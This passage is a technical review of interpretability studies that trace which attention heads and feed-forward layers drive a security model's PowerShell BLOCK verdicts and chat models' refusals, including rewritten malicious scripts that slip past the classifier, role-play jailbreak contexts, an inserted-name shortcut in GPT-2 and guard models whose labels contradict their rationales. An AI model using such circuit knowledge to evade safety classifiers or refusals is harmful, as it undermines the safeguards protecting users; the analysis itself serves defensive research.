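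It is a coincidence that the route with L0H11 and the bundle each flip 87 scripts. The route flips about 29 DownloadFile scripts and the bundle about 23, while the bundle flips more of the DownloadString and IEX scripts. Each patch must flip at least seven scripts that the other does not.

No label flipped in the seven pairs for -EncodedCommand, the family where Fetterman considers the circuit least well supported. If the true flip rate were the overall 30%, seven pairs would still produce no flips about 8% of the time, so there are too few pairs to treat this family as an exception based on flips alone.

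He also argues that different families rely on different groups of heads, and he names the strongest group for six of them. The average changes in his table support his choice only for Invoke-Expression. For DownloadFile, he names the route with L0H11, which flips the most labels, but the four-head and five-head patches both lower the margin more. The differences between groups are mostly small, so the table gives little reason to assign each family its own route.

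### Which script received the patch

Fetterman's path patching results don't fit his description of the method. He describes path patching, his test of sufficiency, as copying activations from a malicious script into a benign one. This should raise the margin, which is below zero for a benign script that the model classifies correctly. In his results, the margins start at an average of +4.71 and fall.

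The recipient was therefore almost certainly the malicious script, and the donor was its benign partner. Otherwise, the paper would have the sign of the margin backwards throughout, which would contradict its own definition of the score.

Replacing a head's output on a malicious script with its output on a benign one is a counterfactual ablation, which tests necessity. Fetterman calls a route validated when it passes both a sufficiency test and a necessity test, but these heads passed two necessity tests, so the experiment doesn't show that they are sufficient.

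So nobody has shown that the four heads' values are enough to make the model block a benign script. They may not be enough if, for example, a later component also requires signals from other heads. Testing this would take one more patched run per pair, with the four heads' values from the malicious script pasted into the run on the benign one.

The larger effect of patching than of ablation also makes sense if the four heads add 1.9 to the margin on malicious scripts and subtract 1.9 on benign ones. Replacing their output on a malicious script with a neutral value would then lower the margin by 1.9, and replacing it with their output on a benign script would lower it by 3.8. These are close to the measured drops of 1.89 and 3.82. This is only one possible explanation, because Fetterman describes ablation only as disabling the heads, without naming the replacement value.

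Fetterman gives L12H2 a special role because including it strengthens the ablation but weakens the patch. He concludes that the head helps with necessity but isn't part of the core needed for sufficiency. That distinction disappears if both interventions test necessity. The patching results for four and five heads also differ by less than 0.02 units. The remaining differences with L12H2 are a slightly larger ablation effect (by 0.28) and nine fewer flips under patching, which may depend on a few scripts close to the threshold.

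### The link from L0H11

Fetterman writes the minimal route as an arrow from L0H11 to the three heads in layer 12. Path patching would test that arrow by changing only the signal that the three heads receive from L0H11. He describes a simpler procedure, which copies the activations of the whole route at once.

If he overwrote the outputs of all four heads, the three layer-12 heads would have the donor's outputs whatever L0H11 sent them. L0H11 could then affect the margin only directly or through other components, so the fall of 3.61 can't show that it works through those three heads.

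If he did isolate the link, the result would be remarkable, because one head's signal to three others, with eleven layers in between, would have 95% of the effect of replacing the outputs of all four heads. Patching the three layer-12 heads without L0H11 would help show which experiment he ran. If that alone lowered the margin by about 3.6, L0H11 would add nothing to the group's effect.

Fetterman calls L0H11 an early detector. A head in layer 0 receives the tokens' starting vectors, so it can't draw on an earlier layer's analysis of what the script does. It can only attend to particular tokens and pass on a mixture of information from them. Since both scripts in a pair contain the suspicious command, any difference between the mixtures must come from the other tokens, either directly or because they compete with the command for attention. The patching results don't show which tokens these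 are. Fetterman treats the wider claim about early detectors, which also includes L0H9, as a discovery that still needs validation.

### The comparison with Llama

Fetterman ran the same kind of analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture. L0H11 was again the most frequent early head, appearing in 14 of the 18 pairs used for discovery. The most important later heads were again in layer 12, led by L12H28, L12H4 and L12H3. The first two also belong to the Foundation-Sec bundle.

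On a smaller set of 74 pairs, he patched increasingly strong groups of heads in each model:

| Group patched | Foundation-Sec, labels flipped | Llama, labels flipped | Llama, change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal route | 24 | 11 | −4.87 |
| Stronger route | about 25 | 18 | −5.45 |
| Wider bundle | about 25 | 36 | −6.16 |

Patching the smallest group of heads in Foundation-Sec flips about as many labels as patching the larger groups, while in Llama the number of flipped labels keeps growing as the patch covers more heads. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited its route from Llama and that security training concentrated it in fewer heads.

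There is good reason to think the matching heads have a shared origin, because these models started from the same weights. Heads with the same number in unrelated models have nothing in common, but here training would have had to move the computation to other heads to produce a different set. The evidence for L0H11 is weaker than the comparison implies, though, because Fetterman counted how often it recurred in Llama but not in Foundation-Sec.

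It is harder to attribute the differences to Cisco's training. Fetterman treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model of Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, but the model card on Hugging Face names Llama-3.1-8B, the version without Meta's instruction training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), who work on the Foundation-Sec models, likewise trace Foundation-Sec-8B to the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The two models in the comparison are siblings:

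| | Without instruction training | With instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's general models | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Cisco's security models | Foundation-Sec-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct |

Fetterman compared only the two models on the right. Meta and Cisco used different instruction training, so a head may be stronger in Foundation-Sec because Cisco's security training or instruction training strengthened it, or because Meta's instruction training weakened it in Llama. Tracing the two models on the left would help separate these possibilities.

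The effect sizes are also hard to compare. As Fetterman points out, patching lowered the average margin on malicious scripts by more in Llama (5.45) than in Foundation-Sec (3.82), but Llama lost a smaller share of its margin, 67% of 8.15 compared with 81% of 4.71. These figures also come from different sets. Foundation-Sec's are from the 293 pairs, and on the set where Llama averaged 8.15, Foundation-Sec averaged 3.75.

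Foundation-Sec correctly classified all 148 scripts in the 74 pairs, while Llama classified 95.3% correctly, seven fewer. The gain came from benign scripts. If the 74 pairs came from the 293 that Fetterman kept because Foundation-Sec got them right, a score at or near 100% was to be expected, even though he used a different prompt here.

### Do feed-forward layers reverse the signal?

Foundation-Sec let through 19 of 153 rewritten malicious scripts whose originals it had classified correctly, while Llama missed none of them. Fetterman examined some of the misses and reports that the layer-12 heads still pushed towards "malicious", but that the residual stream just before layer 13 pointed towards "benign". He attributes the change to the feed-forward layers up to and including layer 12, which he says reversed the heads' signal.

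Only the last of the thirteen feed-forward layers (0 to 12) runs after the layer-12 heads, so it is the only one that can reverse their output by transforming it. The other twelve run earlier, where they can change the input to those heads or add an opposing signal of their own.

Fetterman finds that the effect is spread over layers 0 to 12 and that no single feed-forward layer explains it. That fits a signal that outweighs the heads better than one that reverses them. Suppose the heads contribute +3 along the malicious direction and the feed-forward layers −5, for a total of −2. Removing the heads' contribution would distinguish the two accounts:

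| | Heads present | Heads' signal removed |
|---|---|---|
| The last feed-forward layer turns the heads' signal into −5 | −2 | 0 |
| The feed-forward layers write −5 independently | −2 | −5 |

Removing the signal makes the script look more malicious if the feed-forward layer reverses the signal, and more benign if the feed-forward layers only outweigh it. Fetterman doesn't report this test or the size of each feed-forward layer's contribution.

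One of his results raises doubts about whether the heads' signal survived. In a group of four missed scripts, patching flipped the label every time, which he takes as a sign that the heads still responded to the malicious content. But he doesn't say which script the patched-in head outputs came from. If they came from the original script, they must have differed from the outputs they replaced, or the label wouldn't have changed, so the rewriting must have altered the heads' signal. If they came from another script, the flips show that the heads can still influence the label, but not what they were contributing before the patch.

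Fetterman regards the reversal as specific to Foundation-Sec because, on the same scripts, Llama's state before layer 13 still pointed towards "malicious". A simpler explanation is that Llama started with a larger margin. If rewriting a script lowers each model's margin by 4 units, Foundation-Sec's average falls from 3.75 to −0.25 and Llama's from 8.15 to 4.15. Foundation-Sec then misses the script and Llama doesn't, although both margins fell by the same amount. Llama's errors on benign scripts also suggest that it is more biased towards blocking. Comparing the changes in each model's margin, rather than in its labels, would test this explanation.

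In another experiment, Fetterman replaced the vectors of the suspicious command with an average over the whole vocabulary and left the rest of the script intact. In most families, this lowered Foundation-Sec's margin, as expected if the command counts as evidence of malice. For Invoke-WebRequest, the replacement had opposite effects on the two models, raising Foundation-Sec's margin by an average of 1.13 and lowering Llama's by 1.60. In these scripts, Foundation-Sec's block seems to depend on other parts of the text, and the command itself seems to count slightly against blocking.

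He suggests using such a change of sign to decide which commands a security team should test more closely. The evidence for the sign is modest. The margin rose in 14 of 19 scripts, and 19 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. The model also never receives an average of all token vectors in practice, so the unfamiliar input could explain part of the change.

### A probe that reads its own answer

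Fetterman also trained a linear probe on Llama's residual vector just before layer 13 to predict how much each of four layer-12 heads contributed along the malicious direction. On scripts held out from training, its predictions correlated with the measured contributions at 0.80 to 0.87. He takes this as confirmation that the model encodes each head's contribution in a simple, readable form.

But by that point, the layer-12 heads have already added their outputs to the vector:

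state before layer 13 = state before layer 12 + outputs of the layer-12 heads + output of feed-forward layer 12

The probe's input is therefore a sum that includes the quantity it has to predict. If the other terms were the same for every script, a linear probe could recover the contribution of a single varying head perfectly. The high correlations show that the other terms don't obscure the heads' contributions much. Testing whether an earlier state determines what the heads will do would take a different probe, such as one on the state before layer 12.

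The comparison across models avoids this problem, because there the probe used Llama's state to predict how far Foundation-Sec's margin would move when Fetterman ablated the five layer-12 heads. The correlation was 0.41, so the predictions accounted for about 17% of the variation between scripts. Some of that may come from the probe detecting the command family, since families respond very differently to patching. Fetterman considers the probe too noisy for single scripts and recommends it only for comparing family averages.

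### The nineteen layers after layer 12

Layer 12 is only the thirteenth of 32, though Fetterman calls the layer-12 heads "late" and the state before layer 13 the classification boundary. The layers after it contain 608 heads and 19 feed-forward layers, and he doesn't break down how they contribute to the decision.

Results from other models suggest that much can still happen there. The state before layer 13 comes 41% of the way through Foundation-Sec, earlier than the point where patches began to change the output in Wen and colleagues' chat models or Bhattacharyya and Wein's Llama model. Those were different tasks, so a script verdict could settle earlier. Patching the whole residual vector before layer 13 from a benign script into a malicious one would give an indication of whether it has settled by then, but Fetterman does not report doing this.

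The fall of 3.82 therefore combines the effect of changing four heads with the response of nineteen layers to that change. The four heads may write something close to the final verdict, or they may equally well write a piece of evidence, such as a sign that an address is suspicious, which heads in layer 20 combine with other evidence to produce the BLOCK decision. Later backup components could also make up for part of the loss.

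### Were the test scripts new?

Fetterman separates discovery from validation in his argument and rests his main claims on the 293 pairs. He doesn't say whether those pairs include scripts he used to find the heads. He lists "a more independent validation design" as future work, which suggests some overlap.

Overlap would matter little for the main result if discovery in Foundation-Sec used about 18 pairs, as it did in Llama. Even if all 18 were among the 293 and had twice the typical effect, leaving them out would only reduce the average fall from 3.82 to about 3.6. A head that ranked highly by luck would not keep its effect across hundreds of other pairs.

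The finer choices are less certain because Fetterman used the same results on the 293 pairs to compare the patched groups, to exclude L12H2 from the core, and to name the best group for each family. Some differences between groups were as small as 0.02 units, so a fresh sample of scripts could easily reverse their order. The same script can appear in several pairs, so a new test would have to set aside whole scripts, not just pairs.

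## In other models, do attention heads or feed-forward layers take the decision?

Fetterman attributed some of Foundation-Sec's missed scripts to feed-forward layers that counteracted the attention heads. Studies of other models differ on which kind of component determines the output. In a small classifier of film reviews, attention heads write the label directly, while late feed-forward layers write much of the refusal in several chat models.

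Only attention moves information between positions, so attention heads have to bring the evidence to the position of the verdict. Models differ in whether feed-forward layers process that evidence before the heads collect it, for instance at the position of a suspicious word, or afterwards.

### Heads that write the label

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted one of two actors' names into about 0.3% of the training reviews. One name always came with a positive label and the other with a negative one. GPT-2 learned to rely on the names. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered its accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%.

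They then used path patching on 200 positive reviews that mentioned the negative actor. The donor was the same review with the actor's name replaced by a random name of the same length and gender. L11H2 had the largest direct effect on the margin between the two label words, followed by L10H10 and L10H6. No feed-forward layer had a significant direct effect.

Feed-forward layers did matter one step earlier. When Eshuijs and colleagues patched components' outputs only where they fed into the values of the three heads, the effect came mainly from feed-forward layers, above all the first. According to them, these layers add information about the actor at the position of the name, and the heads move it to the last position in a form that favours one label.

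To test the whole path, they ran reviews with a random name but supplied the path from the first feed-forward layer through the three heads with values from the run with the negative actor:

| Reviews | Accuracy with a random name | Random name, path values from the actor's run | Accuracy with the negative actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 72.1% | 63.5% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% |

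The path alone reproduced more than half of the fall on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. This result tests whether the path is sufficient, and the PowerShell study has no such test. Because the two versions of a review differ only in the name, the test covers only the shortcut, not how GPT-2 uses the reviewer's opinion.

### Removing parts of a code classifier

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) argue that Gemma-2-2b, a general language model with 26 layers, classifies a function as vulnerable when certain attention heads detect no safe coding patterns. They tested the model on 472 C and C++ functions, half of them vulnerable to attack. For each head, they compared how sharply it attended to particular tokens in vulnerable and in safe functions, using only functions that the model had classified correctly. The five top-ranked heads, led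 by L5H2, all attended more sharply in safe code, so Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that these heads detect safe coding patterns.

If that were right, removing such a head should make the model flag safe code. They tested one of the five, L0H2, along with several other parts of the model, on functions that the intact model got right:

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still passed |
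|---|---|---|
| L0H2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| 20 neurons in feed-forward layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |

Removing L0H2 had the opposite effect. The model still passed nearly all the safe functions but missed more than a third of the vulnerable ones. The head may attend more sharply in safe code, but it seems necessary for recognising vulnerable code.

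The model's bias towards "safe" could explain much of the table. The percentages are consistent with a test on 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those are all the functions that the intact model classified correctly, it was right on only 35% of the vulnerable functions but 94% of the safe ones. A model with that bias will miss more vulnerable functions whenever an ablation weakens the evidence it uses, whatever that evidence is.

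Ablating the 20 neurons did more damage than ablating L0H2, but that doesn't establish that feed-forward layers matter more here. Al Atiiq and colleagues chose those neurons because they were more active in vulnerable code, and they report no comparison with 20 random neurons. The whole-layer ablations don't separate heads from feed-forward layers, and they cover only four of the 26 layers. When the researchers instead pasted an average of safe-code states into runs on vulnerable code, the most verdicts flipped at layer 14, which was not among the four. The ablations are good evidence that the model depends on these parts, but not that any of them is specific to the verdict.

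### A guard model that reasons first

Some guard models write a short rationale before they give a label. The evidence then reaches the verdict through generated text, and the verdict may not match the rationale. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that identify a danger in their rationale but still label the request harmless, and others that block a request although their rationale gives no reason to.

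Researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for the attention heads that mattered for the rationale and for the label in several language models. The two groups of heads were partly different, and both varied from model to model. They may differ because a rationale consists of many ordinary words while the label is one of two fixed words, and producing these may involve different heads. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that one group assesses harm and the other applies that assessment.

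Wang and colleagues then trained guard models to keep the activity of these heads close to its pattern in consistent examples. This worked better than applying the same training to random heads or to the last layer's states. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding this step raised the average F1 only slightly, from 81.10 to 81.58 on user prompts and from 80.78 to 81.65 on model responses.

The comparison with random heads suggests that the tracing found heads where intervening during training is useful. It doesn't show how the verdict reaches the output, because intervening on a head can help even if that head doesn't carry the decision. The search covered only heads, so feed-forward layers could contribute more than heads to both steps.

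### Refusals written by feed-forward layers

A chat model that refuses a request writes a reply, and researchers often reduce that reply to a score for its first word. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, used such a score to compare 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair consisted of a base model and its version with chat training. The score at any point in the model is

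refusal score = log(sum of exp(logit) over refusal words) − log(sum of exp(logit) over compliance words)

They computed the score with the logit lens before and after every attention and feed-forward update. If an update raised the score more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, they counted the difference as refusal writing. Feed-forward layers did more of this writing than attention in all 18 chat models. The last quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the positive feed-forward writing in the typical base model and 64% in the typical chat model.

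In all 36 models, however, probes separated harmful from harmless prompts better using attention outputs than feed-forward outputs, with the largest difference in early layers. Weng and colleagues conclude that attention makes the harm detectable and feed-forward layers use that information to produce a refusal.

Both measurements are somewhat biased toward this conclusion. The logit lens understates the contribution of a head whose signal a later layer has to translate. Every prompt in a chat model ends with the same formatting tokens, so attention has to supply everything that distinguishes prompts at the last position, while a feed-forward layer can only transform the information already there.

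Their interventions are more convincing. Weng and colleagues copied attention outputs from a harmful prompt into a run on a matched harmless one, and the reverse, across a range of middle layers. They then repeated the patch while resetting some later feed-forward layers to their original outputs. The share of the patch's effect that this removes is the mediated fraction. For three models, they chose the layers on 50 pairs of prompts and tested them on 50 others, with a reset of the attention outputs in the same later layers as the control:

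| Model | Effect removed by resetting feed-forward layers | Effect removed by resetting attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

The negative values mean that later attention counteracted the patch. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the middle attention layers' contribution to the score seems to pass through later feed-forward layers. No other study compared here tests a route between attention and feed-forward components with both fresh examples and a matched control.

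The evidence for particular feed-forward layers is weaker. In a larger test on 100 pairs, resetting the chosen layers in Gemma removed 82% of the effect when the donor was harmful and 87% when it was harmless. One randomly drawn set of later feed-forward layers removed 74% and 84%. The choice mattered more in Qwen3-8B, where the chosen layers removed 65% and 69% and the random set about 30% in both cases.

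The shift in the first word's score also changed whole replies. Gemma originally refused 14 of 100 harmless requests. It refused 58 when the researchers patched in attention outputs from harmful prompts, and 16 when they also reset the feed-forward layers. For Qwen3-8B, the counts were 11, 39 and 14. But when Gemma reasoned before answering, the counts were 8, 9 and 8, so the patch had almost no effect for the reset to undo.

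### What a distance between predictions measures

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, also point to late feed-forward layers, but as the source of harmful content instead of refusals. They studied six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models with pairs of requests that differ in a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a weapon and one for a tutorial on making a book. They pasted a component's output from the harmless run into the harmful run and calculated

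indirect effect = distance to the harmless run before the patch − distance after it

The distance adds up the differences in probability over all possible next words and ranges from 0 to 2. The effect of late feed-forward layers reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.01 in its base version. Most attention layers had effects near zero.

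A component can have a positive effect without promoting harm. If a chat model refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one, a patch that brings its output closer to the harmless run moves it away from refusing. The late feed-forward layers would then be promoting refusal, as in Weng and colleagues' account. The distance also reflects changes of topic. In Ganguli and Moraffah's worked example, patching one layer changed the most likely next word from "calor" to "shelter", which is neither a refusal nor harmful advice.

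Ganguli and Moraffah's whole-layer results raise a more serious problem. They describe replacing the hidden states at every position in a layer. If the two prompts have the same length, this patch leaves nothing of the harmful run, so the output should match the harmless run at every layer. Instead, they found effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last one. They interpret this as a gate that determines whether the model refuses or complies. The patch they ran must have differed from the one they describe. Until someone explains the difference, their comparison of attention with feed-forward layers adds little support to Weng and colleagues' result.

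### Influential heads in Llama's middle layers

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that affect refusal more than any feed-forward layer they tested on the same scale. They studied requests in a role-play context that changes whether the model refuses. The recipient run had the full context they were testing, and the donor run lacked either its scenario or its closing instructions. They replaced outputs only at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, let the model write up to 256 tokens, and had another language model judge whether the reply gave harmful help. These are the results on 258 requests:

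| Missing from the donor run | Output replaced | Fall in harmful replies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | L15H4, L15H5 and L15H7 | 56.2 (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6) |
| Closing instructions | Feed-forward layer 10 | 33.3 (27.5 to 39.3) |
| Closing instructions | L12H4, L12H13 and L12H22 | 29.5 |

Random groups with the same number of heads in the same layers did not reproduce these reductions, so the choice of heads matters. At least 230 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier analyses in the same project, so Chowdhury and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the effects persist, not as a held-out test. Patching in the opposite direction had smaller effects, of 20.5 points for the layer-15 heads and 1.2 points for the layer-12 heads.

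Chowdhury and colleagues also checked whether feed-forward layer 10 works through the layer-12 heads. On 32 requests, the number of harmful replies fell by 13 when they replaced the feed-forward output, by 11 when they replaced the heads' outputs, and by 17 when they replaced both, so the effects overlap. But the feed-forward layer had the same effect when they held the heads at their original outputs, so its influence must reach the reply by another route. Tests of later components also found no dependence beyond that of matched controls. They conclude that the components have a combined influence but haven't been shown to form a pathway.

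The measurements in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* fit these results fairly well, although its title seems to contradict them. For Llama-3.1-8B, Weng and colleagues patched attention in layers 10 to 17, which include both groups of heads from Chowdhury and colleagues. Resetting feed-forward layers 22 and 23 removed only about a quarter of the effect. In the larger test, resetting the chosen feed-forward layers removed 64%, but resetting a random set of the same size removed 49%. Heads in the middle layers can therefore strongly affect refusal while late feed-forward layers pass on part of their signal and the rest takes other routes.

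One of the heads, L12H4, also came up when Fetterman traced PowerShell verdicts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The overlap is weak evidence that this head carries a general-purpose danger signal, because two random groups of three heads from a layer of 32 share at least one head about 26% of the time. Patching L12H4 alone on both tasks would be a better test.

### How far the methods explain the conflict

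The studies compared components of very different sizes and measured different outputs:

| Study | Output measured | Attention component | Feed-forward component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | Margin between two label words | Single head | Whole layer |
| Al Atiiq and colleagues | Correct labels | Single head | 20 neurons |
| Wang and colleagues | Rationale and label | Groups of heads | None |
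| Weng and colleagues | Score of the first word, and refusals in text | All heads in several layers | Several whole layers |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Harmful replies | Three heads | Whole layer |
| Ganguli and Moraffah | Distance between next-word predictions | All heads in a layer | Whole layer |

A ranking that compares single heads with whole feed-forward layers favors the feed-forward layers, since one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads but only one feed-forward part. Eshuijs and colleagues found that heads write the label despite this bias, which makes their result more convincing. Searches restricted to heads, like the one in the jet tagger, provide no evidence about how heads compare with feed-forward layers.

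The choice between direct and total effects matters just as much. The score that Bouger and colleagues used on the DeBERTa detector measures only direct effects, so it could have missed heads that act through later feed-forward layers.

The token positions studied explain another part of the disagreement. In GPT-2, feed-forward layers had their main effect at the actor's name, before the heads used the result. Weng and colleagues measured and patched only the last position. If feed-forward layers in a chat model detected a dangerous word at that word's own position, their contribution would reach the last position inside an attention output, and the measurements would attribute it to attention. The two studies could therefore be describing the same first step. They would still differ on the last step, because GPT-2's heads wrote the label without any significant direct contribution from a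 feed-forward layer.

The task may explain that remaining difference. An actor's name points to one label regardless of the rest of the review, so a head can copy the answer. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on how several words combine, which may require more processing after the heads have brought them together. No one has tested this by tracing both kinds of decision in one model.

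The result also depends on the model. Weng and colleagues used the same method on Qwen3.5-9B, again without reasoning, and kept the task, position and metric the same. The feed-forward reset removed only 19% of the effect in one direction and 11% in the other, compared with more than 80% in Gemma.

Even a firm result about refusals would not show how a classifier blocks an input, because a chat model's reply depends on many later words, while a classifier's label follows directly from its scores. In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting the feed-forward layers measurably changed the first word's score but hardly changed the number of harmless requests refused, which was 29 of 100 originally, 29 after the attention patch and 31 after the reset. A researcher could test whether Foundation-Sec's BLOCK verdict depends on late feed-forward layers by patching its layer-12 heads from a benign script while holding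 the later feed-forward layers at their original outputs. If the margin still fell by almost 4 units, those layers would not be needed to pass on the heads' effect.
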